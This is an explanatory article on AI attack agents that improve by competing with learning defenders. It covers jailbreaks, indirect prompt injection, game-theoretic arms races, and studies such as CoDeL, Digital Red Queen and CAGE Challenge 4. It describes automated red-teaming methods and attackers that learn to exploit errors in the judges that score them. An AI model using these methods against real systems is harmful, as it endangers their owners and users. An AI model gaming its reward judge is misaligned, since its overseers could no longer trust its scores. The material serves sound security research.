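# Attack agents that learn new techniques by competing with learning defenders, without human-curated data

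## What a self-evolving attack agent would be

A self-evolving attack agent would be an AI system that gets better at attacking software or other AI systems by competing with defenders that also learn. It would discover its methods through that competition instead of copying them from a human-curated collection. The term describes a combination of properties rather than a particular system, and a system can have only some of them.

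Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose, in an organised way, to find its flaws before someone hostile does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), extends the term to searching for unexpected behaviour and opportunities for misuse in AI. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, or in the procedures and controls around it, that an attacker could use (NIST glossary, *vulnerability*). An exploit is the software, data or series of commands that takes advantage of the weakness (CSTA glossary, *Exploit*). A program can have a vulnerability for years before anyone writes an exploit for it.

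Language models, the systems behind chatbots, brought two further kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection hides an attacker's instructions in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for instructions that the system's own user types in. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a jailbreak, which alters the user's request, from an indirect injection, which alters the environment in which the model operates.

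### How a language model becomes an agent, and how reward changes it

A language model by itself turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop with a goal and a list of tools, such as a browser and a command line. The model writes an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next action. The instructions, tools and control code around the model make up its scaffold, which many researchers call a harness. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one of two recent surveys that deal with co-evolution, defines an agent as a pair $a = (m, h)$, where $m$ is the model and $h$ is the harness, and counts the agent as changed when either part changes. An offensive agent runs in the same loop with an attack as its goal.

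Reinforcement learning changes the model half of that pair. The agent makes many attempts at a task. A verifier, which may be a program or another model, checks whether each attempt succeeded and gives it a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that actions from high-scoring attempts become more likely and actions from low-scoring ones less likely. The people training the agent have to define what counts as success, but they don't have to supply correct answers.

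An attacker earns its reward when the attack works. The defender's objective must also account for usefulness, because a defender that refused every request would never lose. Le and colleagues minimize the share of episodes in which an attack succeeds, while requiring average usefulness on ordinary tasks to stay at or above $(1-\delta)\,U_0$. Here $U_0$ is the usefulness of the undefended agent when nobody is attacking it, and $\delta$ is the fraction of it that the designers are willing to give up.

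### What changes, and when

"Self-evolving" is a loose word, and Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, give it a formal core. Let $\Pi_j$ be the whole agent at the time of task $j$, $\tau_j$ the record of what it did on that task, and $r_j$ the feedback it received. A self-evolving strategy is a rule $f$ that produces the next version of the agent from these:

$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$$

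The designer's aim is to choose $f$ so that performance, added up over the whole sequence of tasks, comes out as high as possible. Gao and colleagues then sort systems by what $f$ may rewrite:

- the model's weights, through further training;
- the context, meaning the standing instructions and whatever the agent keeps in memory;
- the tools, as when an agent writes a useful script and saves it for later;
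- the architecture, meaning the order in which the parts run or the way several agents divide the work.

Everything other than the weights belongs to the scaffold, so an agent can evolve a good deal while its model stays the same. Attack agents usually do this by storing a pool of strategies. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the other survey that covers co-evolution, describes DARWIN, a system that keeps a pool of jailbreak strategies from round to round and refines the ones that still work. A defender can also change while its weights stay frozen, as Le and colleagues' does. After each episode, a judge model reads the transcript, and if the agent did harm, the system condenses the failure into a written security policy that it can look up when a later task calls for it.

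Gao and colleagues distinguish learning during a task from learning between tasks, which includes ordinary training before release. For an attack agent, the distinction that matters in practice is whether it learns only in training or also in use. If the agent learns only in the laboratory, its developers can test the finished version and the result will continue to apply. An agent that keeps rewriting its memory in use may, a month later, differ from the version they tested.

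Gao and colleagues count a change as self-evolution only if it comes from the agent's own attempts or the feedback on them, and if it lasts and alters later behaviour. The agent must also do some exploring on its own initiative. It can use data collected beforehand as well, so a self-evolving agent in their sense may still learn from human examples. They set no hard threshold of autonomy. Their range runs from "proto-evolution", such as repeated rounds of training on a model's own output, to a "strong" form in which the system diagnoses and rebuilds itself, and they describe full autonomy as "an aspirational goal rather than the current norm".

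These definitions mainly require that changes persist. In Dong and colleagues' definition, a candidate change must pass an admission check before it becomes part of the state that later versions inherit. A program that tries ten thousand variations on one target, finds one that works, and starts from nothing on the next target has carried out a search, perhaps a very good one, but it has not evolved. The survey by Gao and colleagues also requires a lasting effect, yet it includes a method that updates a model's weights for one hard question and then resets them, so it is doubtful that this method meets the survey's own definition.

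### Fixed opponents, self-play and co-evolution

In the simplest kind of training the target never changes. The attacker looks for whatever input does the most damage to a given model, and the model stays as it is throughout. Dong and colleagues contrast this with a coupled process. Write $P_A^t$ for the set of attacks in play at round $t$ and $P_D^t$ for the set of defences. Each set then updates against the current state of the other:

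$$P_A^{t+1} = U_A(P_A^t;\, P_D^t), \qquad P_D^{t+1} = U_D(P_D^t;\, P_A^t)$$

$U_A$ and $U_D$ are the two update procedures. Holding the defences constant in the left-hand equation gives the fixed-opponent case. The two procedures need not be similar. Dong and colleagues include systems in which a population of attack prompts changes by mutation and selection while reinforcement learning trains the defender.

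Zong and colleagues count a system as co-evolving only if at least two of its parts adapt and each keeps changing the conditions under which the other adapts. Interaction or an exchange of information is not enough. Suppose a company updates its chatbot every month for commercial reasons, and somebody trains an attacker on each new version. Both sides change, but they don't co-evolve, because nothing the attacker does affects the next update. They would begin to co-evolve if the company started training each version on the attacks that beat the last one. Whether co-evolution leads to anything new depends on the game the two sides are playing.

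Self-play is a narrower idea, in which a model's opponent is itself, a copy of itself, or an earlier version. It overlaps with co-evolution, but either can occur without the other. When one model plays both attacker and defender and keeps learning in both roles, as in some of the safety-training systems that Zong and colleagues review, both terms apply. Two unrelated models that train against each other co-evolve without self-play. A model that practises for months against one saved copy of itself uses self-play, but the two don't co-evolve because the copy never changes.

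Zong and colleagues group a model that invents practice tasks for an attacker with the environment, because it does not compete with the learner inside the same task. An attacker could therefore train on an endless supply of machine-made tasks without facing an adversary.

Even in full co-evolution, human designers usually decide how a system changes and what earns a reward, so most systems called "self-evolving" change only their contents. Zong and colleagues divide the field into stages: agents that adapt to one another, then environments that adapt along with the agents, and finally systems that revise their own method of evolving. They put attacker–defender training in the earliest stage and acknowledge that only limited work reaches the last.

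### Four conditions

With these distinctions in hand, the description of a self-evolving attack agent comes apart into four conditions.

1. The agent changes itself. Its own attempts lead to lasting changes in its weights, instructions, memory or tools.
2. Its opponent adapts too, in response to the attacks it faces.
3. The training uses no human-curated attack data, meaning no tasks, examples or labels that people selected or wrote for the purpose.
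4. The resulting attacks are new, with the proviso that novelty comes in degrees, from a fresh wording of an old trick to a kind of attack nobody has described.

No one of these guarantees another, as some invented systems show.

| Invented system | Changes itself | Opponent adapts | No curated attack data | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner with a fixed list | No | Yes | No | No |
| Attacker trained on a human collection | Yes | Yes | No | Unsettled |
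| Attacker facing a frozen target | Yes | No | Yes | Unsettled |

Every night, the scanner checks a company's servers for flaws on a list that its makers compiled. Staff repair whatever it reports, so its opponent adapts, but the scanner itself doesn't change. It may well find a flaw that nobody knew a particular server had, but its makers already knew about that kind of flaw and how to test for it.

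A team might gather five thousand jailbreaks from forums and papers and train a model to imitate them. This is not yet evolution in the sense Gao and colleagues intend, because they call learning "passive" when outside data alone triggers it. If the team then runs the model against a defender that retrains after every round on the attacks that succeeded, and updates the attacker from its own wins and losses, both sides learn. But if a striking attack appears in round forty, the team cannot attribute it to the competition without first comparing it with the five thousand examples and the model's earlier training data.

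An attacker facing a frozen target starts with no examples. It has a goal, a verifier and a target model whose weights and safeguards never change, and it improves by trial and error. It could discover a weakness that nobody has recorded, but once one trick works every time, repeating it earns the full reward, and the attacker has no incentive to find another. Its output can then narrow to a few strategies, a failure called mode collapse. A learning defender is supposed to keep the attacker searching by making the old trick stop working.

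### AI models and ordinary software as targets

The four conditions are harder to check for some targets than for others. The evidence for attacks on AI models differs in kind from the evidence for attacks on ordinary software, but discussions of "AI attackers" often don't distinguish the two.

An attack on ordinary software typically exploits a mistake in code or configuration. A program can often verify that the attack worked, for example by checking whether a protected test file was opened. NIST notes that various organisations keep public databases of vulnerabilities, so a researcher can look up whether a flaw is already on record, though its absence does not prove that nobody knew of it. Ordinary software does not learn from being attacked, so an attacker has an adapting opponent only if someone adds one, such as a security team or a second agent that writes repairs.

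Attacks on AI models exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against relying on the comparison because current language models do not enforce a security boundary inside the prompt. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the centre's experts think prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and they advise defenders to limit the damage.

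Success is also harder to establish against a model. Vassilev and colleagues describe automated red teaming as a setup with an attacker model, a target model and a judge. The judge can be a classifier that rates how harmful the target's replies are, and its ratings can serve as the attacker's reward. The attacker can then learn to exploit any systematic error in the judge, so a high score may reflect the judge's errors as much as the target's weaknesses. But a defender that is itself a model can be trained in the same loop as the attacker, which makes co-evolution much easier to arrange than it is for ordinary software.

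Agents that have tools combine the two targets. A prompt injection works on the model, but its effect may be a payment or a deleted file, which a program can check for. The two targets still require different skills. Learning to talk a model out of a refusal does not teach an attacker to find a memory error in a web server, so a result about one is little evidence about the other.

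## How competition between attackers and defenders produces new behaviour

When both sides learn, how well an attack works depends on the defender's current behaviour, and the defender's next update can make the attack useless. Game theory describes the strategies the two sides would settle on if they learned perfectly. It also explains why they may never settle, and why a long contest can produce no new techniques.

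### The contest as a zero-sum game

Suppose each side has a set of strategies, and let $M_{ij}$ be the probability that attack $i$ succeeds against defence $j$. A player can also mix strategies, choosing among them at random with fixed probabilities. If the attacker uses the mixture $x$ and the defender the mixture $y$, the expected attack success rate is

$$V(x, y) = \sum_{i,j} x_i\, M_{ij}\, y_j$$

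The attacker chooses $x$ to maximize $V$, and the defender chooses $y$ to minimize it. The game is zero-sum because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

A best response to an opponent is a strategy that does at least as well against that opponent as any other strategy would. A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(x^*, y^*)$ in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing alone:

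$$V(x, y^*) \;\le\; V(x^*, y^*) \;\le\; V(x^*, y) \qquad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y$$

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has such an equilibrium. A game may have several equilibria, but they all give the attacker the same success rate, called the value of the game. The attacker can guarantee itself at least that rate against any defence, and the defender can keep any attack from exceeding it.

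Researchers can estimate the matrix $M$ by playing the two sides against each other. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) did this while training a guardrail, a model that approves or blocks each action an AI agent proposes. The researchers saved successive versions of the attacker and the guardrail and recorded how often each attacker achieved its harmful goals against each guardrail. This matrix covers only attacks, so they scored each version of the guardrail separately on harmless tasks. Once usefulness counts towards the defender's score, the game is no longer strictly zero-sum, because the defender can lose points by spoiling a harmless task without the attacker gaining any. The zero-sum game is still the simplest model of the conflict, and it is enough to show how the competition can go wrong.

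### Two routes and one guard

In a simple example, a building has two ways in, routes A and B, and the defender has one guard. An attack on a guarded route succeeds 10% of the time. Without a guard, an attack succeeds 90% of the time on route A and 60% of the time on route B.

| | Guard on A | Guard on B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes A | 10% | 90% |
| Attacker takes B | 60% | 10% |

Let each side train only against the other's latest version, starting with the guard on A.

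1. The attacker learns to take B and succeeds 60% of the time.
2. The defender moves the guard to B, and the success rate drops to 10%.
3. The attacker switches to A and succeeds 90% of the time.
4. The defender moves the guard back to A, and the rate drops to 10% again.

The attacker's best response is now B, as it was at the start. Each of the four steps improved one player's result against its current opponent, but together they returned both players to where they began. Someone who measured attack success only after each defensive update would get 10% every time and might conclude that the defence was working.

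The equilibrium breaks this loop by making both players unpredictable. Let $p$ be the probability that the attacker takes A. With the guard on A, attacks succeed at the rate $0.1p + 0.6(1-p) = 0.6 - 0.5p$. With the guard on B, the rate is $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$. The defender will pick whichever position gives the lower rate, so the attacker should make the lower of the two as high as possible. One rate falls as $p$ grows and the other rises, which puts the best point where they meet:

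$$0.6 - 0.5p = 0.1 + 0.8p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{5}{13} \approx 0.38$$

The same reasoning works for the defender. Let $q$ be the probability of guarding A. An attack on A then succeeds at the rate $0.9 - 0.8q$ and an attack on B at the rate $0.1 + 0.5q$. The defender wants the higher of these to be as low as possible, and again they should be equal:

$$0.9 - 0.8q = 0.1 + 0.5q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{8}{13} \approx 0.62$$

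Putting either number into its equation gives a success rate of $5.3/13$, or about 41%. The attacker takes the weaker-looking route A less than half the time, because the guard usually stands there. Randomising helps the defender, since a guard who always stood at A would let 60% of attacks succeed.

### Equilibrium and discovery

At equilibrium neither player has anything left to learn, but about two in five attacks still get through. How safe an equilibrium is depends on what the defender can do. Adding a second guard would lower the rate to 10%, which more practice with one guard cannot do. Self-RedTeam trains one language model as both attacker and defender, and its paper proves that the defender would respond safely at equilibrium. Such a guarantee can hold only in a game where the defender has a safe response available.

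The players also haven't invented anything, because routes A and B were both available from the start and they have only learned how often to use each. Even perfect training on a fixed list of moves can't add new ones, though it can improve when and how often the players use each move.

Suppose instead that the attacker can explore the building and finds a third route, C, which works 70% of the time when unguarded. Until the defender knows about C, the attacker can take it every time and succeed at that rate. The defender then learns to guard C as well, still with only one guard and the same 10% success rate for the attacker on a guarded route. If both sides then play optimally, the attacker succeeds about 51% of the time. The discovery has raised the attacker's success rate by ten percentage points even after the defender has fully adjusted, while a new lock would lower it.

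An attacker can discover new techniques only if it can use strategies that nobody listed in advance. Language models can do this because they can write any text, and an agent with a command line can also write programs. This makes discovery possible, but training still has to push the attacker to try strategies it hasn't tried before. Training against a learning defender is meant to do this.

*CoDeL* (2026) trains a defence against indirect prompt injection and examines what each side contributes by freezing one at a time. With the defender frozen, the attacker's success rate rose from 27% to 66%. With the attacker limited to a standard set of attacks, the rate fell from 40% to under 5% within three rounds and then gradually to zero, which left the defender little to learn from. When both sides evolved, the rate fell more slowly and less smoothly, from 29% to 3% over ten rounds. The paper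 interprets this to mean that the evolving attacker kept exposing new weaknesses for the defender to repair.

The run with a frozen defender is good evidence that the attacker can improve, because its target stayed the same. The run in which both sides evolved is harder to interpret, because the attacker's success rate also depends on how much the defender improved. A 3% success rate could mean that the attacker improved a lot but the defender improved even more, or that the attacker stopped improving. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar pattern in a real arms race, where the tactics behind attacks that flood websites with traffic keep changing but the number of such attacks barely changes.

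### Why the arms race stalls

Researchers in evolutionary computing encountered these problems long before language models. Their algorithms keep a population of candidate programs, copy the better ones with random changes, and repeat. In the competitive version, a candidate's score comes from its matches against another evolving population. Researchers hoped for an endless arms race, but *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) treats an arms race as only one possible outcome and concludes that experiments up to then had not shown long-term progress overall.

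Cycling is the best-known failure, and the two-route game is a small example of it. It becomes likely when "beats" is intransitive, meaning that strategy 1 beats strategy 2 and strategy 2 beats strategy 3, but strategy 3 beats strategy 1, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) describes populations that make continual progress in the short term but none in the long term, because they keep repeating the same sequence. But intransitivity can also keep a population varied and stop it from settling on one strategy too early, according to *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025).

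Cycling is worse when learners forget. In the toy game the attacker can go back to route A at once, but a neural network that has spent weeks training on one kind of attack may have lost its skill at another and have to relearn it. O'Reilly and colleagues define forgetting as the loss, through further evolution, of the ability to beat some opponent. They distinguish it from overspecialisation, in which an adversary concentrates on beating certain opponents and neglects the rest.

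The standard remedy for both is to keep past opponents and continue training against them. Researchers in evolutionary computing call such an archive a Hall of Fame, after a method that Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew published in 1997. The toy game shows why it works. If each player responds to the other's whole record instead of the latest move, the attacker takes B whenever the defender has guarded A in more than 8/13 of past rounds, and takes A otherwise. The defender guards A whenever the attacker has chosen A in more than 5/13 of past rounds, and guards B otherwise. Both players keep switching, but the proportions of their choices over all rounds approach the equilibrium. This procedure, called fictitious play, dates from 1951, and Julia Robinson proved in the same year that it converges in every finite zero-sum game.

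Large systems choose training opponents in more elaborate ways. Man and colleagues treat the saved attackers and guardrails as moves in a game, compute the game's equilibrium, and draw opponents from the resulting mixture. They also give every saved version a small extra chance of selection so that no old opponent disappears from training, because a repair aimed only at the newest attacker can reopen a vulnerability that an earlier one exposed. *CoER* (2026), another defence against prompt injection, also trains each side against current and past opponents.

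Archives require computing time. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that the number of matches grows in proportion to the population's size $N$ if each member meets one opponent, but takes about $N^2$ matches if everyone meets everyone. With 100 on each side, the first scheme takes 100 matches and the second takes 10,000. The one-opponent scheme also ranks candidates less reliably, because it may score them against different opponents.

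A contest can also stop because one side has become too good. If every attack fails, the attacker has no successes to build on and the defender has no failures to correct. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes this as a loss of gradient, where the gap between the populations is too wide for either to learn by competing. *Substitution of the Fittest* calls it disengagement and says it is likely where the problem favours one side, as security problems often do.

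The arithmetic of reinforcement learning shows how this happens. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker with a widely used method that compares attempts in groups. For each harmful request, the attacker wrote sixteen attacks. Each attack received a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it worked and 0 if it failed, and the size and direction of the update depended on

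$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \eta}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the spread of rewards within the group, and $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all sixteen attacks fail, every $r_i$ equals the average and every $A_i$ is zero. The same is true if all sixteen succeed. Early in the training only 39% of groups gave the attacker anything to learn from, and by the end 89% did.

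Trainers can prevent disengagement by giving the weaker side a head start. *CoER* first trains its attacker to imitate successful attacks written by stronger language models, because an untrained attacker would succeed too rarely to learn. The drawback is that the attacker no longer starts from nothing. Trainers can also periodically test both populations against fixed reference opponents, as earlier researchers did with a set of standard poker strategies. These tests reveal when the contest has stalled but don't restart it.

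### Mode collapse

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the usual training objective, which is to maximise expected reward and so favours repeating the single best attack. The alternative is to train the attacker to write each attack $y$ with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$\pi(y) \propto R(y)$$

If two attacks earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, a pure maximiser always uses the first, while a proportional attacker uses the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Even a proportional objective may not keep attacks varied enough. *Active Attacks* (2025) gives examples in which attackers with this objective still settled on a few easily found weaknesses.

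Evidence is mixed on whether a learning defender prevents such narrowing. In the examples from *Active Attacks*, earlier methods converged on a single category of harm, while the same kind of attacker covered six of eleven categories when its target adapted. Tava found narrowing even though the defender was learning throughout, in three runs that each updated the attacker 24 times and the defender 12 times. By the end, the three attackers retained 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's diversity, measured as the average distance between numerical representations of attacks written for the same request. Meanwhile, their success rates against the original, untrained defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

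The two results measure different things. An attacker could spread across more categories of harm while writing more uniform attacks within each. Tava also did not run a comparison with a frozen defender, so the narrowing might have been worse without co-training. The decision to end training early took interim results into account, which makes the confidence intervals less reliable than they look, although the close agreement between the runs is some reassurance. In two of the runs, diversity rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level before it fell, so stopping after the first few updates would have led to the opposite finding.

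Training against a population of opponents addresses both collapse and overspecialisation, since a trick that works on one defender may fail on the next. For this reason, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained OpenAI's attacker against a varied group of defenders. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) argues for populations on both sides, with scores that combine results from every pairing. Each side would keep solutions that balance conflicting aims differently, instead of ranking them all on one scale. It is a position paper and does not introduce a new algorithm.

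### Digital Red Queen

Unlike the two-route game, Core War, a programming game from 1984, has an open-ended space of strategies. Players write small programs, called warriors, that run together in the memory of a simulated computer. A warrior wins by making the others crash while it keeps running. Code and data share memory, so a warrior can overwrite its opponents, copy itself or change its own instructions. The game's language can express any computation, but programs written in it can run only inside the simulator.

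Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, published in January, had a language model evolve warriors for this game. Each run starts with one human-written warrior, $w_0$. In the first round the model evolves a warrior to beat it, and in each later round $t$ it evolves one to do well against all the earlier champions together:

$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Fitness}(w;\, \{w_0, \dots, w_{t-1}\})\big]$$

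At every step of a battle, the surviving warriors divide a fixed amount of credit, so a warrior's fitness increases when it survives longer and when it eliminates rivals. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new programs and modifies old ones, but its weights never change.

To guard against collapse within a round, the search sorts candidates by how many processes they launch and how much memory they touch, and keeps the best program of each type. An unusual but mediocre program can therefore survive long enough to become the ancestor of a good one. When Kumar and colleagues removed this sorting and kept only the best program, the results got worse, especially in later rounds.

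The researchers first tested what programs learn from a fixed opponent by running one search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the resulting programs beat or tied 96.3% of those warriors, but the average program beat or tied only 27.9%. Each program had specialised in the opponent it trained on.

The main experiment used 96 different starting warriors, with a separate run for each. Each full run appears to have lasted 20 rounds, since together they left 1,920 archives of candidates. To judge the champions, the researchers matched them one-on-one with 317 human-written warriors and measured generality, the share that each champion beat or tied with. This is close to a true held-out test, since each run had met only one human-written program, its starting opponent. Average generality rose over the rounds, whether new warriors trained against only the latest champion or against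 a longer history. One warrior the researchers chose as an example beat or tied with 84.5% of the human-written programs.

This result is stronger evidence than a rising score inside the contest, because the test programs did not change. But it doesn't fully isolate the effect of new opponents, because later rounds build on the champions of earlier ones and some of the gain may come from accumulated search. An equally long run against one fixed opponent would help to separate the two effects.

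Training against more past champions reduced cycling, as the theory of archives predicts. Kumar and colleagues counted trios of champions in which each beat the next in a circle. Raising the number of past champions in training from one to ten cut the total by 77%.

Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike. The researchers measured each warrior's behaviour by its scores against all the human-written programs, and these scores varied less across runs as the rounds went on. The code stayed as varied as before, so the runs were producing different programs that behaved similarly. The effect is weak. It appears only in statistics over many runs, and on the fitted curve full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Still, it suggests that competition in this game favours one robust, general style of play over an ever-growing variety of styles.

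The experiment therefore gives better evidence for generality than for invention. The researchers' example of creative synthesis is a warrior that combines self-replication with "bombing", which means scattering crash instructions through memory. Human players already used both techniques. The model also had a manual for the language with an example program, and it could modify the human-written starting warrior.

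Sakana AI's own account, *Digital Red Queen*, presents the method as a minimal version of earlier self-play techniques. Unlike in attacker–defender training, all the warriors have the same role, and an old champion never adapts to the warriors that beat it.

### Co-evolving teams in a simulated network

CAGE Challenge 4 comes closer to ordinary computer security. It simulates an organisation's network, in which a red team of software agents tries to disrupt services, a blue team of five agents defends, and simulated staff do their jobs. The blue team loses points when attacks or its own countermeasures stop the staff from working. The original challenge trains only the blue team. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (Hemberg, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends it so that the red team can learn too.

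Each evolved controller was either a table giving the probability of each action in each state or a short program built from grammar rules. In some runs, a language model proposed the changes to the programs. Each side trained first against a scripted opponent and then against an opposing population that was also evolving. Each population had ten members, and in the co-evolved runs every attacking controller faced every defending one.

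Co-evolution made both sides' scores fluctuate, with lower peaks and higher troughs. When only one side learned, its score climbed higher and stayed there. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a weaker agent, because scores also depend on how good the opponent is. In the toy game, an attacker scores 90% against a guard who never leaves B, but can't do better than 41% against a guard who plays the equilibrium.

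A fair comparison would test both kinds of team against opponents that neither had trained on, and Hemberg and colleagues list the lack of such a test among their limitations. The best defenders also had no room to improve against the scripted red team, because some randomly generated blue controllers scored a perfect zero against it before any evolution. Chance may also have widened the gap. The figures include the best of ten controllers in each generation, and controllers that faced a single scripted opponent ran in fewer simulations, so their lucky results were less likely to average out.

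Like the attacker with two routes, the red agents in this study couldn't invent new kinds of attack. They chose from a short list of ready-made actions, such as scanning for machines or taking over a service. They could learn to order and time these actions better, or to choose better targets.

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audited the benchmark with the two defenders that later work usually uses as reference points, and found that most of the difference between their scores came from how often each tried to restore machines. Actions in the simulator take several steps, and if an agent receives a new instruction while it is still busy, the simulator drops the instruction without reporting an error. The simulator also deducts one point from the blue team for every instruction to restore a machine, including the ones it drops, and the benchmark's published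 reward tables omit this penalty. The penalty accounted for about 40 of the 51 points separating the two defenders, and for 41.4% of all the points one of them lost.

Chance also had a large effect on scores. Against the standard attacker, 88.9% of the variation in that defender's episode scores came from randomness in its own choice of actions, and the rest came from differences between scenarios. The standard error of an average over 100 episodes was about 6.3 points, which is larger than the gap of less than five points between first and second place on the challenge's leaderboard.

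The choice of attacker affected the defenders' scores most. Rice and colleagues wrote a second scripted attacker with the same actions as the standard one but a stronger focus on causing damage. Both defenders lost about six times as many points against it as against the standard attacker. Neither defender had changed, so their original scores were a poor guide to how they would do against a different attacker.

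The audit did not cover the co-evolution study by Hemberg and colleagues, and the audit's figures don't carry over directly because the study used different controllers and much shorter episodes. But dropped instructions could also affect the study's results. Its program-style controllers could check whether the last action had succeeded, failed or had an unknown result, but the grammar gave them no way to check whether it was still running. Both red and blue controllers may therefore have issued instructions that the simulator dropped. If so, evolution would have selected among them partly for how well the timing of their instructions happened to fit the simulator's.

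## What training without human-curated data removes and what it keeps

Training without human examples has a precedent in board games. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, first learned from databases of games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned through self-play, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave a more general program, AlphaZero, no knowledge of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) beyond the rules.

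AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays against itself. In each position, a neural network produces a probability for every move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate $v$ of the final result. A search uses the rules to explore promising continuations and returns better move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. When the game ends, the rules determine the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces the quantity

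$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term brings the network's estimates closer to the actual results, and the second brings its choice of moves closer to the search's. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small.

In 100-game matches, AlphaZero won 28 games against the chess program Stockfish and drew the other 72. It beat the shogi program Elmo 90 times and lost eight times. During training, it also often played each of the twelve most popular human chess openings, which it must have rediscovered because it trained on no human games.

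An attacker can have some of these advantages. In a sealed test environment, the rules are exact because the computer runs each command and shows its real effect. A planted test file shows almost as clearly as checkmate whether an attack succeeded. Neither advantage is available for a live organisation, because no simulator exactly reproduces its staff and settings. Attacks on a language model have no list of legal moves, and often only a fallible judge is available to assess whether an attack succeeded.

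AlphaZero's random start is harder to copy. Two players who move at random still finish their games, and the network can learn from the wins and losses. Random characters typed at a command line would almost never form a working attack, so nearly every reward would be zero. An attacker that works through language or code therefore starts with a model pretrained on an enormous amount of human text.

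### Absolute Zero

A board game also supplies its own practice material, since every game begins from the same position. A language model that practises reasoning needs a stream of problems, and people usually collect them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, published in May of that year, had the model write its own. One model plays two roles, proposer and solver, in a repeating loop:

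1. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input for it. Its instructions include some of its earlier tasks and ask for something different.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects programs that crash, use a package on a banned list or give different outputs on two runs. For the rest, Python's output completes the task.
3. The solver sees part of the task and supplies what is missing. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.
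4. Python checks the answer, and the training algorithm updates the model on the rewards from both roles.

The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer earns a learnability reward, which depends on how often the solver succeeds. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of the solver's tries that succeed, the reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

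With eight tries at each task, the formula gives these values:

| Successes in 8 tries | Success rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of "moderate difficulty" earn the most, but the formula gives its highest reward for a single success. Their description fits better once chance comes in. A proposer can't fix the number of successes. It can only write a task that the solver has some probability $p$ of solving, and a very hard task will often produce eight failures and no reward. Over eight independent tries, the expected reward is

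$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{propose}}] = 1 - p - (1-p)^8$$

This is highest at $p \approx 0.26$, or about two successes in eight. With more tries, the best target moves towards harder tasks.

This reward differs from a zero-sum contest, in which a defender does best when every attack fails, because the proposer earns zero when the solver fails completely.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks. Training raised the average score of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder by 5.7 points in the version with 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), by 10.2 in the 7-billion version and by 13.2 in the 14-billion version. The 7-billion version scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model in the comparison, which had been trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. Llama 3.1, a model from another family, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5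 when it was trained with a method that used curated problems. It also produced some worrying reasoning traces.

Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although every practice task was a programming puzzle. The 7-billion-parameter coding model's score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics and from 56.6 to 61.6 in coding. The training may have drawn out mathematical ability that the model already had from pretraining.

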